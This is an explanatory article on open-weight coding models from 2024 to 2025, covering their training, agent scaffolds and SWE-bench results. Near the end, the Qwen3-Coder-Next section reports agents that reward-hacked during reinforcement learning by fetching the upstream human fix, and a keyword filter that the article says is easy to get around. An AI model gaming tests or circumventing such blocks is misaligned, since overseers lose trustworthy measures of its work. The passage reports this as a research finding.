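# Open-weight coding models from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, 2024 to 2025

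## The open code models of 2024: DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Codestral and Qwen2.5-Coder

Open-weight coding models are language models for programming whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Closed models stay on the servers of their developer or a partner, and outsiders use them through a service. An open-weight release does not have to include the training data or the training code, and its licence may forbid some uses. But anyone who has the weights can keep running the model offline and retraining it on new examples, whatever its developer later decides.

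Between June 2024 and July 2025, the best open-weight models went from writing single functions to working as coding agents, in which a language model repeatedly reads files, edits them, runs tests and reacts to the results. Most of the strongest models came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI, and the French company Mistral AI also contributed. The starting point was three 2024 releases, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Mistral's Codestral and Qwen2.5-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote short programs about as well as OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, but all three were far worse than GPT-4o at repairing real software.

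### Writing a function and repairing a repository

HumanEval, long the standard test of code models, consists of 164 small Python exercises. In each one, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, which together contain all the information the model needs. The model writes the rest of the function, and a set of tests checks the result.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested models on tasks much closer to a programmer's daily work. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The human fix changed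 about 33 lines on average. The model's patch counts only if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still do. The best model in the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It solved 4.8% when given exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, which suggests that finding the right files was a large part of the difficulty, but far from all of it.

SWE-bench Lite is a subset of SWE-bench with 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified, another subset, has 500 tasks that human annotators checked for problems. OpenAI released it in August 2024 together with the benchmark's creators. Solving a third of the Verified tasks was a good score that year. In later archived results from the evaluation company Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solve at least 90% of the tasks at every difficulty level.

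A score on SWE-bench also depends on the scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a limit on steps. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by testing OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite in different setups. The model solved 2.67% of the tasks when a search engine picked out some files and it had to write its patch in one go, 11.0% with a plain Linux command line and many turns to use it, and 18.0% in the team's own scaffold, also called SWE-agent. That scaffold shows a file in windows of 100 lines, requires a narrower query when a search returns more than 50 hits, and rejects edits that introduce syntax errors. Without its special edit command, the score fell to 10.3%. A successful run in SWE-agent cost $1.67 on average, compared with $0.13 for the single-shot method.

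Designers of scaffolds disagree about how much freedom to give the model. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes Agentless as leading the model through a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and lets it decide how to proceed. A fixed sequence is less demanding because the model doesn't have to plan. A SWE-bench score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and is hard to interpret when the scaffold isn't reported.

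### DeepSeek-Coder-V2

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in June 2024 under a permissive licence that allowed commercial use. The larger of its two versions has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them on any one token (the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its layers contain many small sub-networks and a routing step sends each token through just a few. It therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of 21 billion parameters, but a machine must still hold all 236 billion in memory, which takes about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. As a result, many people who were free to download the model lacked the hardware to run it. The smaller version, Lite, has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them per token.

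Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) built DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from an intermediate checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2, a general-purpose model that had already been trained on 4.2 trillion tokens. They trained it on 6 trillion more, of which 60% were source code, 10% mathematics and 30% natural language. Most of the code came from GitHub repositories created before November 2023. They used simple rules to remove near-duplicates, files with very long lines and files with few letters, and found more material on the web with a small text classifier seeded with sites such as Stack Overflow. The resulting collection had 1.17 trillion tokens of code and related text in 338 programming languages, up from 86 languages in the first DeepSeek-Coder. Source code made up 3.6 trillion of the 6 trillion training tokens, so the model was presumably trained on that collection about three times over.

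The team tested the new collection by training one-billion-parameter models before relying on it. A model trained on a trillion tokens of the old data scored 30.5% on HumanEval, while one trained on a trillion tokens of the new data scored 36.0%.

The first DeepSeek-Coder could take in 16,000 tokens at once, a small part of a large codebase. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Zhu and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that rescales how a model represents the positions of tokens. They then trained the model for 1,000 steps on sequences of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on sequences of 128,000. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 300 million tokens of instructions and answers so that it would respond to requests instead of continuing the text.

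The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned more reward. It used about 40,000 prompts in code and mathematics, and every code prompt came with test cases. The team trained a second network, a reward model, on the compiler's pass-or-fail results and used its scores as the reward for code. They chose this over rewarding the raw result, which is one if a program passes every test and zero otherwise, because some prompts had too few tests to cover everything the program was supposed to do. A wrong program could therefore pass, and training would reinforce the mistake. A reward model trained on many results can smooth out some of the errors in individual ones. On two in-house sets of LeetCode programming problems, it worked clearly better than the raw signal. Those problems are short and self-contained, so the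 experiment does not show which reward is better for longer work.

The results depend heavily on the kind of test. These are the percentages that Zhu and colleagues reported:

| Test | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Codestral | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (single Python functions) | 90.2 | 78.1 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent contest problems) | 43.4 | 31.0 | 45.7 | 43.4 |
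| Aider (edits to short Python programs) | 73.7 | 51.1 | 63.9 | 72.9 |
| Defects4J (bugs within one method) | 21.0 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| SWE-bench (issues in whole repositories) | 12.7 | 2.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored within a point of GPT-4o on HumanEval and higher than every other model in the comparison on Aider, a benchmark of 133 editing exercises. On SWE-bench it solved 12.7% of the tasks, fewer than half as many as GPT-4o. That was still an improvement for open models. According to DeepSeek, its model was the first open one to pass 10%, and the older DeepSeek-Coder, with 33 billion parameters, had solved none of the tasks.

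The paper reports SWE-bench scores without naming the subset or the scaffold. The subset was very probably Lite or another set of 300 tasks, because every score in the column ends in .0, .3 or .7, as percentages of 300 must; 12.7% would be 38 tasks and 26.7% would be 80. The scaffold is harder to guess. DeepSeek's figure for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo is 22.7%, whereas Yang and colleagues got 18.0% from the same version on Lite with SWE-agent, which suggests a different set-up. The models in the table can still be compared with each other if they all ran in the same scaffold. Comparing 12.7% with a later score from elsewhere is much less informative, which is one reason why the scores of 2024 and 2025 do not form a single curve.

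In the paper's abstract, DeepSeek claims that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 outperforms GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on coding and mathematics benchmarks. In the conclusion, it concedes that the model is significantly worse than GPT-4 Turbo at following instructions, and blames this for the poor results on SWE-bench. That may be part of the explanation, but it fits awkwardly with the model's high Aider score, since Aider also checks whether a model delivers its edits in the requested format. DeepSeek did use the format in which a model writes out the whole file, which is easier to get right than a list of changes. Unlike SWE-bench, Aider also does not require a model to find its way around thousands of files.

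### Codestral and filling in the middle

Mistral had released Codestral a few weeks earlier, on 29 May 2024. It has 22 billion parameters, all active on every token, and was trained on more than 80 programming languages. According to the news site The Decoder, it could take in 32,000 tokens. Mistral later described it as optimised for fast, frequent use, mainly for completing and correcting code and writing tests. This made it a model for the programmer's editor, where suggestions have to appear while someone is typing.

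Ordinary training prepares a language model badly for completing code in an editor. The model learns to continue a text from the left, but a programmer's cursor is usually in the middle of a file, where new lines have to fit the code on both sides. Fill-in-the-middle training deals with this by rearranging the examples. A program cuts a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, then reorders them as beginning, end, middle, with special markers at the joins. The model still only predicts the next token, but when it gets to the middle, its context already includes the text on both sides of the gap. In use, the editor sends the code before and after the cursor in the same order, and the model generates what is missing.

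DeepSeek applied this rearrangement at a rate of one half when it trained Lite, but did not use it for the 236-billion-parameter model. Lite benefited, averaging 86.4% on a test of restoring single missing lines, level with the older 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder and ahead of Codestral's 83.0%. Codestral did better where completion depends on other files. On the Python part of RepoBench, Zhu and colleagues measured 46.1% for Codestral against 38.9% for Lite, and Codestral's lead grew as the input got longer. Because these results come from a competitor, they are decent evidence that Codestral did its intended job well. Completing a line inside a repository is a different skill from fixing a fault in one, however, and Codestral scored only 2.7% on SWE-bench, which tests the latter.

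Codestral was also the least open of the three. Mistral AI (2024) introduced a new Non-Production License for it, which permits research and other non-commercial use. The company explained that others were building "high-margin products" on its models without always contributing to its success. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Codestral*, called the licence "extremely restrictive". The licence forbids supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and rules out hosted services. A business that wanted Codestral had to pay for Mistral's own service. Willison credited the company for saying "open-weights" and not "open source". Mistral planned to keep releasing other models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use.

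### Qwen2.5-Coder

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in September 2024, and on 12 November Qwen (2024) announced four more sizes: 0.5, 3, 14 and 32 billion. Five of the six models use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while the 3-billion model has Qwen's own research licence. None is a mixture of experts. At two bytes per parameter, the largest needs about 65 gigabytes for its weights, roughly a seventh of what DeepSeek-Coder-V2 needs.

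The Qwen team also built its coding model by continuing to train a general one, Qwen2.5, on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. According to *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), these included source code in 92 languages from GitHub repositories created before February 2024, along with pull requests, commits and notebooks. They also included web text that mixes code with explanation, such as tutorials and documentation. The team filtered this web text with small classifiers in four rounds, over which the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter test model on HumanEval and a similar test, MBPP, rose from 41.6% to 46.8%. Larger classifiers brought no significant benefit. The team's explanation is that small ones rely on surface features of the text, which are enough for this filtering.

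A third source was synthetic code. The team generated it with an earlier model, CodeQwen1.5, and kept only the code that ran. This removed broken programs but not those that ran and did the wrong thing. The rest of the data was mathematics and general text from Qwen's other models.

Hui and colleagues tested several mixtures of training data on the 7-billion-parameter model. Trained only on code, it averaged 31.3 over all their tests; with 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics, it averaged 55.0. They adopted the second mixture and wrote that it had beaten even those with more code. That was true of the average, but the code-only model scored slightly higher on the two coding measures, with 49.8 against 48.3 and 40.3 against 38.3. In exchange for a point or two of coding ability, the adopted mixture made the model much better at arithmetic and general questions. Its score on GSM8K, a set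 of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.8 to 64.5. This is a good trade-off for a programming assistant, but it does not show that text and mathematics make a model better at code.

Qwen2.5-Coder was trained first on single files, in sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, and then on about 300 billion tokens of longer material, in sequences of up to 32,768. In the second stage, the fill-in-the-middle exercises gave the model several complete files from a repository, with their paths, and required it to fill a gap in the last one. YaRN extended the context limit to 128,000 tokens for the larger models. The team finished with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. To decide which answer was better, the team ran the code on generated tests for self-contained problems and used another language model to judge the rest.

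Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic and author of the newsletter Import AI, thought the main innovation in Qwen2.5-Coder was more data. In a passage reposted by Willison (2024), he added the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5 to the 5.5 trillion used for Qwen2.5-Coder, and guessed that the total of about 23 trillion was the largest anyone had disclosed for a single model.

Qwen announced that its 32-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o at coding, and the results in the technical report roughly support this. The model scored 92.7% on HumanEval, against 92.1% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on recent LiveCodeBench problems (31.4% against 34.6%) and on Aider after two attempts (73.7% against 74.4%). GPT-4o was no longer the strongest model, however. The October version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 86.5% on Aider, and OpenAI's o1-mini,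 which reasons at length before it answers, scored 60.0% on LiveCodeBench. The report also gives DeepSeek-Coder-V2 a HumanEval score of 85.4%, while DeepSeek had reported 90.2%, so a gap of a few points between two developers' figures may be due to differences in testing.

The report contains no result for SWE-bench.

### The missing practice with tools

In December, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They ran it in OpenHands, a scaffold that gives a model a command line and a file editor and leaves the planning to the model. As released, Qwen solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists 29.8% for the same version of GPT-4o that Qwen had matched on short programs, and OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o in the Agentless scaffold. The scaffolds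 differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but scaffolding alone seems unlikely to explain a factor of four.

The model got stuck in 29.4% of the tasks, repeating the same action at least three times in a row. Its training data contained finished files, files with gaps, and questions with answers, but hardly any records of someone working through such a task by searching a project, trying a change, reading an error message and trying something else. DeepSeek's diagnosis of weak instruction-following does not explain this failure well, because Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored 79.9 on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit instructions, nearly twice the 40.9 that Hui and colleagues recorded for DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

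Pan and colleagues then prepared 2,438 real tasks from 11 Python projects that do not appear in SWE-bench. Installing the software for each task and getting its tests ready to run took about 200 hours of human work. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted tasks from this collection, and the team kept 491 successful runs of about 19 turns each. Fine-tuning on those runs alone raised the Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The runs contained only about nine million tokens, compared with 5.5 trillion in pre-training, so the model must already have had much of the necessary knowledge of code but had not learned to use it over many steps. *SWE-smith* (2025) took the same approach with 5,016 successful runs and SWE-agent as the scaffold, and the same model reached 40.2%.

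Both experiments trained models by imitation, and in the first, the model imitated closed models. When Pan and colleagues trained their improved model on its own runs in OpenHands, it did not improve further, although a similar attempt in a more tightly scripted scaffold did help. Getting a model to improve through its own trial and error was harder, and the developers of the 2025 models attempted it with reinforcement learning in live software environments.

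## How the 2025 models were trained to work as agents: Devstral, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder

To learn software repair by trial and error, a model needs projects that run, each with a fault to fix and tests that check the fix. Between May and July 2025, Mistral AI, Moonshot AI and Alibaba each released an open-weight model that had learned partly from its own attempts in such projects. Mistral used a small research collection of these projects, while Moonshot and Alibaba built systems that could run at least 10,000 test environments at once.

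### Devstral

Mistral AI released Devstral in May 2025 with All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands scaffold. Devstral has 24 billion parameters, all active on every token. According to its official description page, *Devstral Small 1.0*, the developers started from Mistral Small 3.1, a general model that can also read images, and removed its image-processing component. They kept its context limit of 128,000 tokens, which leaves room for a long record of files, commands and error messages.

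Four months later, *Devstral* (Rozière, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) outlined the training. The team ran an agent on tasks from SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues' collection, using OpenHands as the scaffold and unit tests to judge the patches. They then trained the model to imitate the recorded runs, first on a larger set that met a loose, rule-based standard, then on only those that passed the strictest filters. After that, the model made new attempts of its own, and the team trained it further with "policy optimization", a general term for reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's behaviour directly.

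Pan and colleagues had not benefited from training a model on its own runs in OpenHands. It is unclear how much Mistral gained from doing so, because Rozière and colleagues give no scores from before and after this step. They also don't name the reinforcement learning algorithm or the model that produced the original runs, or say how many runs or how much computing they used. Another developer could therefore follow the same steps but not reproduce Devstral.

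In July, Mistral released an updated Devstral. To make it work better outside OpenHands, the team added training runs in various made-up scaffolds and wrote the model's commands in two formats.

Other developers used only one of the two stages. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes two open 32-billion-parameter agents: Skywork-SWE, fine-tuned on runs that had passed the tests, and DeepSWE, trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSWE suggests that developers can skip the imitation of agent runs, at least when they start from a capable general model such as Qwen3-32B.

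### Kimi K2

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) published a much fuller account of its training in *Kimi K2*. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. Nearly all of its layers contain 384 sub-networks called experts. A router selects eight of them for each token, and one additional expert processes every token.

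K2's design follows DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, also with eight in use. Moonshot added experts because, in small-scale experiments with the number of active experts fixed, a larger pool reduced the model's prediction errors. A model with 48 times as many experts as it used per token, the ratio in K2, needed about 41% less computation to reach a given error than a model with eight times as many.

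Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on earlier text, from 128 to 64. With a context of 128,000 tokens, 128 heads would have raised the computation needed to run K2 by 83%, but in the team's tests, doubling the heads reduced the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. The saving matters much more for an agent, whose context fills up with files and command output, than for a model that answers short questions.

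K2's pre-training used 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge. It ran on Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The set-up required at least 256 chips, but Bai and colleagues don't say how many they used or for how long.

Kimi K2's developers considered good human writing scarce, so they had a language model rephrase some of it for training. In a trial, an early version of K2 scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, after ten passes over the same encyclopaedia text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewordings. In the full training run, the developers reworded each large collection of knowledge text at most twice.

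Moonshot also chose its optimiser, the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, to get more from each token. Models trained with this optimiser, Muon, had learned more from the same data than models trained with the standard AdamW, but their attention scores tended to grow out of control. An attention score determines how much one token draws on another, and the model computes it by multiplying a "query" from the first token with a "key" from the second. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the highest scores soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each attention head after every update and scales down the weights that produce it if it exceeds 100. If the highest score is 400, QK-Clip halves both the query weights and the key weights, which reduces their product, the score,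 to 100. Where several heads share part of a key, QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged and quarters the corresponding query weights instead. About 12.7% of the heads needed this scaling at least once in the first 70,000 steps, which covered roughly 4.7 trillion tokens, and none did afterwards. The training run had no sudden jumps in error.

### Simulated tools and real sandboxes

Ordinary text rarely shows an agent at work, so Moonshot generated its own examples. It started with tools, functions that a model can call to do things like search a calendar or query a database. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It then generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. To do this, it divided broad fields such as financial trading and robot control into narrower applications, then created tools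 for each application, with a description and a defined interface for every tool.

Next, the team generated thousands of agents by combining different sets of tools with different standing instructions. The team gave each agent tasks ranging from simple to complex. Every task had a rubric for what counted as success, how the agent was likely to use its tools, and what to check along the way.

Moonshot produced the runs by simulating the agent's users and tools. A language model played the user, with a personality and writing style, and talked to the agent over several turns. Another simulator stood in for the tools. It kept track of the effects of earlier calls, so that a booking cancelled early in a run would stay cancelled, and it sometimes returned errors or partial results. A language model then judged each run against the rubric, and the team kept only the runs that met the criteria.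 This gave K2 tens of thousands of examples to imitate.

A simulated tool may respond in ways the real one never would, and a judge may approve a run that would have failed in practice. Bai and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and for coding and software engineering they also used real sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the agent's programs run and test suites measure the results. They report that the synthetic data significantly improved K2's use of tools, but they do not report comparing the model with and without it.

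### Learning from test results

Imitation limits a model to the kinds of runs already recorded, but in reinforcement learning K2 generated its own. Moonshot turned a large number of GitHub pull requests and issues into tasks, each with a problem description and executable tests. Its system supported more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. One reason to run so many attempts in parallel is to keep the chips busy, since agents often have to wait for programs to finish. The system also paused the longest runs and resumed them in the next round of training, so that a few slow attempts did not delay the rest.

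K2 makes several attempts at each task, and training minimises the average of this quantity over the attempts:

(r − r̄ − τ · log(p′ / p))²

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and r̄ is the average reward for all attempts at that task. The model that made the attempt gave it probability p, and the model in training gives it probability p′. The larger the constant τ, the less the model changes in one round. The quantity is zero when log(p′ / p) equals (r − r̄) / τ, so training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

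Suppose that K2 tries to fix a bug four times and one attempt passes the tests. The passing attempt earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25. The passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failed one is 0.25 below it. Training aims to make the passing attempt more likely and the failed ones less likely, by amounts that depend on these differences and on τ. If τ were 1, the target would be to make the passing attempt about 2.1 times as likely and each failed one about 22% less likely.

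If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about which attempt was better. Tasks therefore need to be difficult enough that only some attempts pass. For mathematics and logic, Moonshot measured how often an earlier version of K2 solved each problem and kept the ones of moderate difficulty.

The model can't meet all these targets exactly, because the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to one. An exact rule would subtract a correction that guarantees this, but a handful of attempts is too few to estimate it reliably, and Moonshot uses the average reward instead. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that this substitution acts as an extra penalty on large changes in probability, especially when few attempts pass. If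 a quarter of attempts pass and τ is 0.1, their formulas imply that failed attempts keep about 7% of their previous probability, compared with about 0.02% under the exact rule. Smaller updates should help with difficult bugs, where four attempts give a poor estimate of the true success rate. However, Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on mathematics problems, so the benefit for software repair is an inference.

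The method still depends on good tests. DeepSeek had used a reward model to make up for incomplete tests, while Moonshot looked for high-quality tests written by people for K2's contest problems. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers longer, so Moonshot also set a length limit for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it.

For tasks with no objective test, such as creative writing, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against a set of rubrics, and the preferred answers earned more reward. Moonshot kept retraining K2 as a judge on results from tasks with an objective test, hoping this would also improve its judgement on tasks without one. Bai and colleagues warn that their rubrics discourage disclaimers and hedging, so K2 may sound more certain than it should.

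### Qwen3-Coder

Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder on 22 July 2025. Its largest version has 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Qwen's model card lists 160 experts, with eight in use at a time. It gives a context limit of 262,144 tokens, about twice that of K2 at launch. Like K2, the model answers without first writing out a long chain of reasoning.

Qwen3-Coder's pre-training was much more specialised than K2's. It used 7.5 trillion tokens, of which 70%, or about 5.25 trillion, were code. Qwen used the older Qwen2.5-Coder to clean and rewrite noisy data.

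Reinforcement learning then took two forms. In the first, the model wrote code in response to a request, and the reward depended on the result of running the code. Qwen argued that nearly all coding tasks suit this kind of training, not only the programming contests that other developers had concentrated on, because they are "hard to solve, easy to verify". It automatically generated test cases for a broad range of everyday programming tasks, and reported that the training also helped with other kinds of tasks.

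In the second form, the model worked on problems like those in SWE-bench over many turns, planning, using tools and reacting to the results. Qwen saw the supply of environments as the main obstacle and built a system on Alibaba's cloud that could run 20,000 of them in parallel. That is twice the number Moonshot gave for K2, but both numbers measure capacity, not how many different tasks each model trained on or for how long. Qwen's announcement omits the reward formula and the algorithm.

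### The recipe in a smaller model

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail, but about a smaller successor. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion on each token, less than a tenth as many as Qwen3-Coder uses. The details can't all apply to the earlier model, since some of the data dates from after its release, but they show how Alibaba's team had come to approach the problem.

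The biggest change was in the number of tasks. Pan and colleagues had prepared a few thousand with considerable human work, whereas Cao and colleagues used an agent. For each suitable pull request on GitHub, the agent built an environment to run the project and wrote a script that had to fail on the faulty code and succeed on the repaired code. Some scripts used shortcuts instead of testing the repair. The team filtered these out automatically, trained a model specifically to build environments, and used another agent to remove ambiguous tasks and unsuitable tests. This produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories.

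The team made about 850,000 more tasks by adding bugs to working software. A language model or a set of rules inserted each bug into a project that already had tests. The team kept the bug only if it made a test fail and undoing the change fixed it. The team then generated a description of the bug, as a user might report it, and removed the test files that exposed it so that the agent could not read them. This method yielded about 170 bugs per repository.

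The large Qwen3-Coder, acting as the teacher, worked on the synthetic tasks in six scaffolds, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the team discarded runs that failed or contained malformed commands. The team then trained the small model on the remaining runs in an intermediate stage, mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary code and text. More of this training improved its results in the scaffold that had produced the runs, but the gains carried over poorly to others. Runs from OpenHands helped little in SWE-agent, though runs from SWE-agent helped somewhat more in OpenHands. This fits Mistral's decision to vary the scaffolds in its second version of Devstral. With the amount of data held constant, Qwen3-Coder-Next also did better on SWE-bench Verified when its training included more command formats.

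After further fine-tuning, the team trained four specialist versions of the model, for web development, use in programmers' tools, single-turn coding questions and software engineering. It then trained a final model to reproduce the abilities of all four. The software engineering specialist learned from complete attempts to fix code, on tasks that were neither too easy nor hopelessly hard. The team rewarded it for completing the task and penalized it for running out of turns or issuing malformed commands. During this training, the average length of an attempt rose from 50 turns to 130. Devstral, by comparison, gained nothing when Mistral raised its limit from 50 turns to 100.

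Qwen3-Coder-Next solved about 71% of SWE-bench Verified in each of three scaffolds, close to the scores of open models with several times as many active parameters. Cao and colleagues conclude that the scale of agent training, and not just model size, drives progress in coding agents. Their results support this only in part. The results show that a model with 3 billion active parameters can become a capable agent, but this one learned from the runs of a model with 35 billion active parameters, which had also rewritten much of its web data, so the larger model had to be trained first.

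Because training rewarded agents for passing tests, it also rewarded them for copying the human fix instead of writing their own. A copy of a GitHub project can contain later versions of the code, including that fix, so the team removed the links, branches and tags that would have led an agent to it. As reinforcement learning continued, the agents found new routes, such as reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading it again with a different program. Agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team could not cut it off entirely. Instead, it blocked any command that contained both a link to a repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent why. After inspecting runs by hand, Cao and colleagues reported that the cheating had effectively stopped. However, a rule that looks for particular words is easy to get around, and a hand inspection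 can miss a method that nobody has thought of.

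## How close they came to the closed models

Going by the developers' own figures, the best open-weight models of July 2025 were about six points behind Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Release | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral | May 2025 | 46.8% |
| Devstral, updated | July 2025 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 67.0% (69.6% with up to 500 turns) |
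| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | May 2025 | 72.7% |

Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder are too close to rank. Their scores differ by 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500, and scores in this range have a standard error of about two points. An agent's score also varies from run to run. SWE-rebench, a benchmark that adds new tasks every month, warns that publishing only the best of several runs may overstate what an agent can do.

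These scores can't be compared directly with DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 12.7% from June 2024, which came from an unnamed scaffold and probably a different set of tasks. The *Kimi K2* paper shows how much the set-up matters even when the tasks stay the same. K2 solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified when it wrote a single patch in the scripted Agentless scaffold, and 65.8% when it had a command line and an editor. It reached 71.6% when it made several attempts and a verifier picked the best. The closest comparison from 2024 is the 7.0% that Pan and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Coder, which was also an agent's score on the Verified tasks. Differences in set-up could explain some of the 60-point gap between that model and Qwen3-Coder, but surely not most of it.

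### Where Kimi K2 still trailed

Moonshot compared K2 with Claude Sonnet 4 on a range of coding tests, with Claude's extended reasoning switched off because K2 had no such mode. These are the percentages:

| Test | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest problems) | 53.7 | 48.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, one patch without tools | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | 39.1 | 40.8 |
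| SWE-bench Multilingual (issues in several languages) | 47.3 | 51.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, as an agent | 65.8 | 72.7 |
| Multi-SWE-bench (issues outside Python) | 18.3 | 29.2 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev (code to reproduce research papers) | 27.8 | 43.3 |

K2 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on contest problems and matched it when both wrote one patch without tools. When both worked as agents on SWE-bench Verified, Claude led by seven points. That lead is less certain than it looks, because Moonshot copied Claude's 72.7% from Anthropic, which had used its own set-up. But Moonshot ran Multi-SWE-bench and PaperBench itself, and Sonnet 4 scored more than one and a half times as high as K2 on both. SWE-bench Verified covers only Python, so a model can do well on it and still be much weaker on other software. The exception was SWE-Lancer, where K2 nearly matched Claude.

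The same paper gives some support to the idea that agent training distinguished K2 from other open models. Tools can distract a model rather than help it if it hasn't practised with them. Moving from the single patch to the command line and editor raised K2's score by 14 points, but it raised the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 by only two and lowered Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3-235B by five.

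### What outside testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the government. In November 2025, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length before it answers. K2 Thinking solved 56.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while its developer, Moonshot, had reported 71.3%. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 63.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 66.7%. CAISI's results put K2 Thinking more than ten points behind Opus 4, compared with about one point on the developers' figures.

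CAISI also scored Opus 4 about six points below Anthropic's own 72.5%, so its lower score for Moonshot's model doesn't mean that Moonshot made up its number. In a later evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI explained that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, the scaffold and the token budget. In 2026 it ran every model in the same simple agent with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a small fraction. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning uses up this budget sooner than one that writes less.

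CAISI had found a similar gap in its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek trailed most on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. On SWE-bench Verified, V3.1 scored 54.8%, 12 points behind Opus 4, which solved 22% more tasks.

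CAISI's numbers are also a better record of how quickly open models improved than the developers' announcements, because they all come from one tester. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, solved 25.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its May update solved 44.6%, and V3.1, released in August, solved 54.8%. K2 Thinking, released in November, solved 56.2%, only 1.4 points more. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, solved 42.6%, so the strongest open coding models in these tests were Chinese.

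### Turning a gap in scores into months

A capability lag is the time by which open models trail closed ones. The simplest way to measure it is to find the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model, then count the months between their releases.

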